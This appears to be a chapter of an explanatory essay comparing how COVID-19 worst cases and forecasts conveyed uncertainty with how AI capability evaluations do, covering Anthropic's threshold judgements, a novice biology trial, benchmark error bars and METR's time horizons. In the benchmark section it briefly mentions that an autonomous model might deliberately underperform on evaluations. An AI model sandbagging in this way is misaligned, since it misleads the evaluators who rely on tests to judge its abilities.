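*Following the Science*, by the philosophers Richard Bradley and Joe Roussos, quotes British government guidance that describes a reasonable worst case as challenging but plausible and "not a prediction of what will happen". To count as reasonable in the National Risk Register, a worst case must have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring. The label can therefore apply to a disaster with a 1 in 20,000 chance and to one with an even chance. SAGE's papers did not give their own cut-off, so readers had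 to guess the probability, and in 2020 British ministers guessed both too high and too low.

### The 80% figure

In February 2020 all four UK governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. At the fatality ratio in Report 9, this would have meant nearly half a million deaths. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February "a lost month" and finds that none of the governments appreciated the danger, partly because they had received misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

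The label "worst case" probably made this worse, because it suggests a run of bad luck. But once containment had failed, the 80% figure was close to the expected result of doing nothing. In Imperial's simulation of an epidemic that nobody tried to stop, 81% of people were infected under quite ordinary assumptions about the virus. Ministers could make that outcome unlikely only by acting, so they had no reason to be reassured by the label.

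This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because in early February nobody knew how easily the virus spread or whether China could contain it, so the chance of a large British epidemic was uncertain. But that chance rose steeply over the month while the planning figure stayed at 80%, so a reader who followed only that figure would have missed the increase.

### The slide of 31 October

On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. In his speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), he said that the virus was spreading faster than the scientists' reasonable worst case and that deaths could reach "several thousand a day" unless the government acted. Vallance had just shown television viewers a chart with four curves of daily deaths in England over the winter. The highest curve, from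 Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at more than 4,000. The other three came from Imperial, LSHTM and Warwick, and peaked at 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900, according to Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?*

In October 2020, the COVID-19 epidemic exceeded the worst case then in force, SPI-M-O's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020), which SAGE had agreed on 30 July. A leaked version showed infections staying flat throughout October, but they roughly doubled every fortnight. An MP asked Vallance how a flat October could be either reasonable or a worst case. Vallance replied that the modellers had worked from assumptions that others gave them.

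The four curves were early work on a replacement worst case. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, Ferguson explained that a worst case is supposed to be pessimistic, so the modellers had assumed an R of 1.3 to 1.5 and almost no benefit from England's regional restrictions, the tiers introduced in mid-October. By the time Vallance showed the chart, the government's published estimate of R was 1.1 to 1.3.

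That difference matters a great deal over a winter. In the simple model from the first section, with a five-day infectious period, an R of 1.4 multiplies infections by about 88 in eight weeks, and an R of 1.2 multiplies them by about nine. (A real epidemic would slow down before reaching the higher figure, because people would acquire immunity or stay at home.)

Critics quickly treated the highest curve as a failed forecast. Tom Goodenough reported in the Spectator that Carl Heneghan of Oxford University had called the chart "now proven to be incorrect", because it implied that 1,000 people a day would already be dying. BBC News reported in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* (2020) that the actual average was a quarter of that, and that the modellers had already produced a lower estimate, which the briefing did not use.

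MPs questioned Vallance and Whitty on 3 November (transcript in Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Vallance refused to call the Cambridge curve discredited, saying it was a scenario to inform planning. He said he had told viewers to rely on the six-week projections, which had tracked events well over the previous month, and he apologised for any confusion. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, pointed out that one slide had shown deaths at two to four times the spring peak, while the next had shown hospital admissions only about 25% above it.

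Whitty then said that he had never used anything that looked more than six weeks ahead with any minister. Hunt asked why the public had been shown a chart that was too unreliable for ministers. Vallance answered that the prime minister had also seen it.

The critics were right about the start of the Cambridge curve. It described a month that was already over, and the model's assumptions could not explain a fourfold error in its figure for the present. Their criticism of the peak was weaker. The chart's title said that it showed deaths "if no changes in policy or behaviour", and the lockdown changed both, so nobody could check the projected peak of 4,000 daily deaths. Daily deaths passed their spring peak in January 2021, but that doesn't show the chart was right, because a more transmissible variant had taken over by then.

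Other evidence supported acting even without the chart. Whitty told the committee that English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by the day of the hearing. Ferguson reported that admissions were doubling every 17 days. At that pace, deaths would double twice, from about 250 a day to 1,000, roughly the spring peak, by early December. The six-week projections showed a similar rise, although they too contained mistakes. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that officials had to cut the top of the published ranges for deaths and admissions by a third, leaving an upper figure of 1,010 deaths a day by 8 December.

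A more frightening number had therefore replaced a more reliable one that supported the same decision. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, told reporters he was disappointed to see the chart shown, but he thought the situation warranted "radical action". Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, asked whether ministers were choosing figures to suit the policy, and abstained in Parliament's vote on the lockdown.

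The government had also acted late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Ministers therefore did too little about the risk earlier in the autumn, then used the most extreme version of that risk to defend their decision.

### What the statistics regulator objected to

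The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, intervened within a week. Its chair, David Norgrove, said he recognised the pressure on those involved, but that public confidence depended on full transparency about the data behind decisions. *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020), from the authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, reports that officials published the sources for the slides three days after the broadcast. It adds that Johnson had invoked the reasonable worst case, a model for operational planning, although nobody had openly shared its data and assumptions.

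Ed Humpherson (2020), the head of that office, wrote to Vallance, Whitty and the chief statisticians of the other UK nations on 5 November. He asked governments to publish the data behind any public briefing alongside it, to release a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions when anyone cites the model in public, and to publish the figures that justify key decisions. He and Norgrove both objected that outsiders could not tell where the 4,000 figure came from. Neither said that the figure was wrong or objected to the lockdown.

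In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) agreed the next day that timely publication mattered. He pointed out that SAGE had already published over 400 items, and blamed some delays on his office not owning the data. He had also told MPs that the worst-case scenario belonged to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, not his office. Whitty favoured publishing as much as possible, but warned the committee that people read extreme projections as "This is what is going to happen".

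Whitty's worry is fair, but the October slide is a poor argument for secrecy, because the public saw the alarming curve but not the assumptions behind it. Anyone who had seen the assumed R of 1.3 to 1.5 next to the official estimate of 1.1 to 1.3 could have worked out within minutes that the curve was too steep.

### Why one worst case is too little to choose by

Bradley and Roussos argue that national policy should not be based on a worst case, even a well-documented one, so transparency would not have answered their objection.

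A single worst-case scenario does not show the range it came from. Suppose the plausible scenarios all put R between 1 and 3 in one situation, and between 2 and 3 in another. The worst case is the same in both, but in the first the epidemic may barely grow, while in the second it is certain to grow rapidly. A minister who sees only the worst case cannot tell these situations apart, and so cannot tell whether a policy would work in most of the plausible scenarios or only in the worst one.

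They would also like scientists to state their confidence in a range. An adviser might say that her best estimate of R is 1.1, and that she has little confidence in this exact value but is fairly sure R lies between 1 and 1.2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already asks its authors for such judgements.

Which scenario is worst depends on which harms are counted. SAGE ranked scenarios by infections, hospital admissions and deaths. A scenario with fewer deaths but a collapse in incomes and schooling might be worse overall, and a ranking by physical health alone would not show this.

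Bradley and Roussos's most original objection is that using a worst case to choose a policy is circular, because how bad things can get depends on what the government does. SPI-M-O got round this by agreeing key values, including R, with the Cabinet Office. The resulting worst case assumed that certain measures were in place and worked as planned, so it could easily be milder than the true worst case. Bradley and Roussos suggest that this is why outcomes so often exceeded the official figure, and the flat October in the July scenario fits their explanation well.

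The circularity is less of a problem when a scenario's policy assumption is explicit. "If nothing changes, deaths could reach this level" is a good reason to consider changing something, and Whitty described the purpose of a worst case to MPs in much those terms. The October chart's title stated its assumption, whereas the July scenario's assumption had not been stated publicly. But the chart did not indicate how likely its curves were, so Bradley and Roussos's first objection still applies.

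Bradley and Roussos do defend the worst case for local planning. A regional hospital manager has to decide how many operations to cancel to free beds. Cancelling them does some harm, C, and running out of beds does much more, L. If the chance of a surge is p, and cancelling would prevent the shortage, she should cancel whenever p × L is greater than C. If running out of beds would be 50 times as bad as cancelling the operations, she should prepare for any surge with more than a 2% chance. She can decide without a precise forecast if she knows whether the chance is above 2%, but she can't learn that from a label whose range starts at 1 in 20,000.

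### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

AI developers take a similar precaution with their capability thresholds. Tests often don't show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold, and several developers have responded to such doubt by adding the safeguards anyway. This follows the hospital manager's reasoning, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than helping somebody to start an epidemic.

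Like "reasonable worst case", "we cannot rule it out" could equally describe a remote possibility or a near certainty. It also specifies no number of deaths or infections, and it has no official minimum probability like the one in the National Risk Register.

Developers end up in this position partly because failed attempts are weak evidence. Suppose that a model tries a dangerous task 50 times, independently, and fails every time. Its true success rate, p, need not be zero. The chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

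(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds almost 6% of the time would still fail all 50 tries in one test out of 20. Dividing three by the number of tries gives an approximation of that success rate.

| Tries, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 5.8% is not negligible if an attacker can keep trying. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%.

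The bound also depends on the tries being independent, which they often are not. If the 50 tries consist of five tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, the testers have only five observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is then 45%. The calculation assumes that the testers drew out the model's best performance, which is a separate source of doubt.

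### Anthropic's biology judgements

Anthropic took its first precautionary step of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, though it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It called the step precautionary and provisional. It did rule out a higher threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

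By autumn 2026, Anthropic's lower biology threshold concerned chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and its higher one concerned novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

| Model | Threshold | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
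| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out, added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Treated as reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed |

The question about Mythos 5.2 concerned a more serious kind of weapon than the one considered in 2025, so someone who hears only that the model "had not crossed the threshold" could easily be misled into thinking that the danger had receded. The two recent judgements also need different evidence. A developer can treat a threshold as reached without proving anything about the model, but a finding that the model has not crossed one is a claim about what it cannot do, and is therefore subject to the problem of the 50 failures. In his November review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,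 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the Mythos 5.2 judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### The trial with 153 novices

Most of the tests behind such judgements take place on a computer, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

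The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type widely used in gene therapy.

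Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

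The interval is so wide because hardly any participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested that AI may have helped. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A later analysis, not planned in advance, pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

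The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology benchmarks did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It does not show that Anthropic's precaution in May of that year was a mistake, even though Claude Opus 4 was one of the models tested. The results did not rule out a considerable effect, and they measured how average novices performed, whereas anyone judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has to consider unusually able or persistent novices.

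The trial provides even less evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that newer models and more practised users could change the result, and that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Other limits of the trial could also lead readers to overestimate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own.

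### Is "cannot rule out" heard as "can"?

News coverage sometimes presents a risk that has not been ruled out as an established one. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra biological safeguards and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune nevertheless reported in a headline that OpenAI was warning that the agent had the ability to aid bioweapons development. Time had been more careful in May, when it reported that the newest models might be capable of helping terrorists and quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, saying that the company was not claiming to know that its model was risky.

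Official documents have mostly kept the qualification. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written for governments by an international panel of experts, says that several developers added safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that AI "could" open new ways to make harmful pathogens. In these few examples, the October 2020 error of presenting a possibility as an expectation seems to have recurred in at least one headline, but not in official wording.

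The February 2020 error, in which officials know of a danger and do too little, would be harder to spot, because a document can repeat a warning accurately without leading to any action. The Action Plan did propose a response, which was to require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Bradley and Roussos's argument supports this sort of policy, because it would be useful whether or not any particular model has crossed a threshold.

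## What the error bars leave out

An error bar covers only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation, and both epidemic modellers and AI evaluators have published ranges that left out important ones. The wide interval in the trial with 153 novices accounted for chance variation, but not for the possibility that undergraduates in a ready-made laboratory differ from the people officials worry about.

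### Sampling, inputs and structure

Sampling error arises because any dataset covers only some of the possible cases. If a modeller uses data from 200 patients to estimate how long people stay infectious, data from another 200 will give a slightly different estimate. Statisticians have standard formulas for this error, and collecting more data reduces it.

A model also needs many values that nobody has measured well, such as how much people will cut their contacts when asked to. Modellers can allow for this uncertainty by running the model many times with different values and reporting the spread of the results.

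Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model represents the real situation. The simple model in the first section assumes that any two people are equally likely to meet. If people mix mostly within their own towns, the answer will be wrong, and trying other values of β and γ won't show by how much.

Edeling and Crommelin, two computational scientists in the Netherlands, want error bars on any model result that guides policy, because a single figure is dangerous near a hard limit. For example, a model may project slightly fewer intensive care patients than there are beds, while its uncertain inputs leave a considerable chance that the beds will run out. Error bars that are too narrow are also dangerous, because readers will treat anything outside them as nearly impossible.

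### IHME's first forecasts

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, began forecasting daily COVID-19 deaths in every US state over the next four months, with a 95% interval for each forecast. The model came up at White House press conferences within days. Its first version fitted a smooth curve to reported deaths and did not simulate how the infection spread.

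*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths in each state with the numbers that Johns Hopkins University recorded. The recorded deaths should have fallen outside the forecast intervals in about 5% of states, but on the first four days they did so in 51% to 76% of them.

| Day | States with fewer deaths than the interval | States inside the interval | States with more deaths than the interval |
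|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 31 March | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 1 April | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 2 April | 29% | 49% | 22% |

On 30 March, deaths were below the forecast interval in nearly half the states, and the next day they were above it in about half. An epidemic doesn't reverse that quickly across a whole country, so uneven reporting of deaths probably explains much of the change. If so, the intervals were too narrow to cover even ordinary noise in the data, apart from any error in the choice of curve. The forecasts also did not reliably improve as the day approached. For 31 March, the intervals issued two days ahead contained the actual number of deaths in 45% of states, and those issued one day ahead did so in only 33%.

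IHME updated the model several times in April, and next-day coverage rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals had become much wider, while the central forecasts were no more accurate. After a major revision in early May, the intervals narrowed again and next-day coverage dropped to 45%. Coverage alone is a poor measure of a forecaster, because anyone can reach 100% by predicting between zero and a million deaths every day.

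New York was one of the few places where the first version of IHME's model made consistently accurate next-day forecasts. But *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) checked forecasts for the state up to 14 days ahead and found that the actual outcome fell outside the 95% interval for 45.7% of IHME's predictions from the last week of March. For a University of Texas model, the share rose from 14.6% one day ahead to 67.5% 14 days ahead.

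### Varying the inputs of CovidSim

IHME's intervals were at least public and easy to check. Imperial's Report 9 listed death totals for different policies and values of R0, but without intervals. The simulation behind it, CovidSim, has 940 input settings, and somebody had to choose a value for each.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested how much those choices mattered. Many of the settings, such as those for vaccination, had no bearing on COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers examined 60 settings and picked the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran a later version of the code 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, drawing the 19 values from ranges based on data or expert opinion.

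Report 9 projected 8,700 British deaths under the stricter scenario. The average over the new runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs produced five or six times as many. The published figure was near the bottom of the range containing the middle 68% of results, so even someone who fully accepted the model should have considered it optimistic.

The researchers also compared the spread of the inputs with the spread of the death totals, each as a fraction of its average. The model doubled the spread in the looser scenario and tripled it in the stricter one, where inputs that typically varied by 10% would give death totals that varied by about 30%. Three of the 19 inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation: how far distancing reduced contacts, how soon infected people isolated, and how long people took to become infectious after catching the virus.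 The first two depend on how people behave, so more laboratory work would not have settled them.

Although the new ranges were wide, recorded UK deaths were well above the range for the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario fitted only somewhat better. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues conclude that varying the inputs is not enough, because the results also depend on the model's structure and the chosen scenario. Their experiment can't separate these two causes of the mismatch, since the UK did not follow either scenario exactly. They also note that Report 9 was never presented as matching the death counts of the following months.

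### Which doubts a model makes visible

Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, say that models "domesticate" uncertainty. A real epidemic involves more uncertainties than anyone can handle. A researcher who builds a model selects a few of them, makes those precise and ignores the rest. The model's error bars then describe only the uncertainty that remains after assuming the model is right.

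Modellers may leave out a source of uncertainty for reasons that have little to do with the decision their model is meant to inform. It may belong to another discipline, or the model may have no way to represent it. Thorén and Gerlee note, for example, that modellers usually keep new variants of the virus out of short-term forecasts, because nobody can say which variant will appear, and including every possibility would make the range uselessly wide. Leaving them out is sensible modelling, but the health minister who receives the forecast still has to deal with a new variant if one arrives.

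A simpler model tends to give a narrower interval. It has fewer values to estimate, so the same data allow a more precise estimate of each one. Someone comparing two forecasts may then prefer the cruder model because it looks more certain.

Adding detail to a model does not reliably make its projections more accurate. A Swedish model from April 2020 represented households, workplaces, travel, hospital capacity and people's reactions to news of deaths. It projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if the country kept its existing measures, but about 6,000 people died. Thorén and Gerlee think one possible reason is that each extra process required more parameter values that the model's builders, who were not epidemiologists, had little basis for choosing.

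They conclude that an interval around a result can hide as much uncertainty as it shows unless readers know what the modeller left out. Their preferred remedy is for modellers and officials to work together from the start, so that the model includes the uncertainties that matter to the decision.

### Keeping score at the Forecast Hub

The standard format of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allowed researchers to score dozens of models on the same weeks. The hub's organisers needed a score that IHME's wide April intervals could not have beaten. They used one that penalises both width and misses. For a single 95% interval:

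score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better. Suppose one team forecasts 400 to 600 deaths and another forecasts 480 to 520. If 500 people die, each team's score is the width of its interval, so the first scores 200 and the second scores 40. If 550 people die, the first still scores 200, but the second scores 40 for its width plus 40 for each of the 30 deaths above its interval, or 1,240 in total. The hub averaged scores like this over intervals of several widths.

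*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. It compared 28 sets of forecasts, including a naive baseline that repeated the latest week's figure with a range around it.

| Forecast of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Average score relative to the baseline |
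|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast (ensemble) | 90% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 0.79 |
| Lowest coverage of any model | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble clearly performed best, with 39% less error than the baseline, and only two individual models had 95% prediction intervals with coverage as close to 95%. IHME's later model was usually more accurate than the baseline, but its intervals were still too narrow.

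The models performed worse at critical times than they did on average. They generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% interval contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

Forecasts of cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline in state-level forecasts. Deaths are easier to forecast because most of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive. A rise in cases has fewer early signs, which is also why officials would have found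 good case forecasts more useful.

An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Only three of the 26 models in the study of case forecasts assumed that people would change their distancing or other behaviour during the forecast period. The hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change, but most teams made specific assumptions about policy and behaviour, so their intervals were valid only if those assumptions were right. In December 2021, after repeated failures, the CDC stopped posting the case forecasts.

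### The error bar on a benchmark score

AI evaluators have a simple formula for the sampling error of a question benchmark. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 72% to 88%. If a second model scores 85% on a different set of 100 questions, nobody can say with confidence which model is better. With 1,000 questions, the interval for a score of 80% shrinks to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

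This calculation treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool and estimates how much the score would vary with another draw. It assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each group about the same text, and that answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then only as informative as about 33 independent questions (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the interval widens to between 66% and 94%.

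The formula also doesn't account for leaked questions. If 20 of the 100 questions were in the model's training data and it gets all of those right, a score of 80% means that it answered only 60 of the other 80 correctly, or 75%. Many leaked questions will even make the error bar narrower, because they raise the score and p × (1 − p) shrinks as scores approach 100%.

The score also depends on elicitation. If a better prompt would raise the score from 80% to 90%, the model's true ability is outside the interval of 72% to 88%. Poor elicitation always makes a model look weaker than it is, so adding more questions will not remove the error. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn that evaluators may then wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They think evaluators can sometimes rule out this mistake when the concern is misuse by people, for example by testing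 versions without safety training, which the public cannot access. They see no current way to rule it out for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately underperform or use methods that nobody thought to test.

Finally, even a perfect estimate of a model's performance on the test may be a poor guide to anything else. Suppose a model answers 97% of 500 easy questions correctly, with one try at each. The formula gives an interval of about 95.5% to 98.5%, but we can't tell from single tries how many of the questions the model would get right every time.

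If the model failed the same few questions every time, it would answer 97% of the 500 correctly five times in a row. If its mistakes were random, it would do so for only about 86% (0.97^5). A hospital that relies on a model every day needs to know which is true, whereas an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR tried to make AI models' scores easier to interpret by using units that people understand. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks.

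METR takes the geometric mean of skilled professionals' successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no usable times, an expert supplies a value. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this was the case for 29% of the tasks. The AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

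Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how sharply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, compared with zero at the 50% horizon. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5, so the task has to be about one-fifth as long.

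| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 54 minutes |

The real gap can be larger. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

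### Common misreadings

Much of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results, corrects misreadings of those results. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI agent works on it, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

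The human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped considerably when people judged the work as a whole. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do an employee's day of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers and businesspeople nevertheless share screenshots of the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

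### What METR's interval covers

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws a new set of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because METR draws whole families, its intervals account for similarities among related tasks, which the simple benchmark formula leaves out.

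The resulting intervals can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around an estimate of 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. When a model can do nearly every task in the test, only the longest tasks show how much further it could go, and the test had few of those. METR had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January, but only to 31 (METR, 2026).

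In a research note that March, METR (2026) listed sources of uncertainty that the interval left out, with a rough size for each. One was the shape of the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also showed that, with the fitted curve, better performance on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point further out.

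METR also checked for leaks by removing its public tasks, about 15% of the total. This changed most models' horizons by less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks. METR suspected that the model was simply good at that type of task, and that a handful of tasks can sway the result.

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably in the set partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

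Another correction goes the other way, raising time horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, got this result by accounting for people who failed the tasks. METR averages only the times of those who succeeded, so a task that several people failed is harder than its average time suggests.

METR thinks most reasonable choices still give a figure inside its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than any of those choices. Resampling accounts for that selection only among the tasks METR has, so it can't show how a model would do on a kind of work the test lacks.

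In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation by removing a term that had flattened the curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The November 2026 results

Those tasks had become too easy, so METR built longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) obtained the 27-hour figure on the new tasks, all of which had checkable answers. They found that horizons had grown from roughly one hour in March 2025 and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

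The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they show that equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. In their reanalysis, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as difficult for AI models as tasks that took 30, so going from three minutes to half an hour was much easier than going from half an hour to five hours. Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how capable it is now, so a regulator could not determine this from the growth rate alone, even if that rate were reliable.

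METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27 hours should therefore not be read as covering a researcher's whole job, although Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

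The gap between tests and real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios suggest that the choice of tasks can matter far more than anything METR's interval covers, but they don't measure the error in METR's results, because Naam's projections convert scores from another index into METR's units.

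### No outcome to score against

Within a week of IHME's first forecasts, anyone could check about 200 of them, covering some 50 states on four days, against the deaths that followed. The CDC withdrew its case forecasts because a running score showed they were unreliable.

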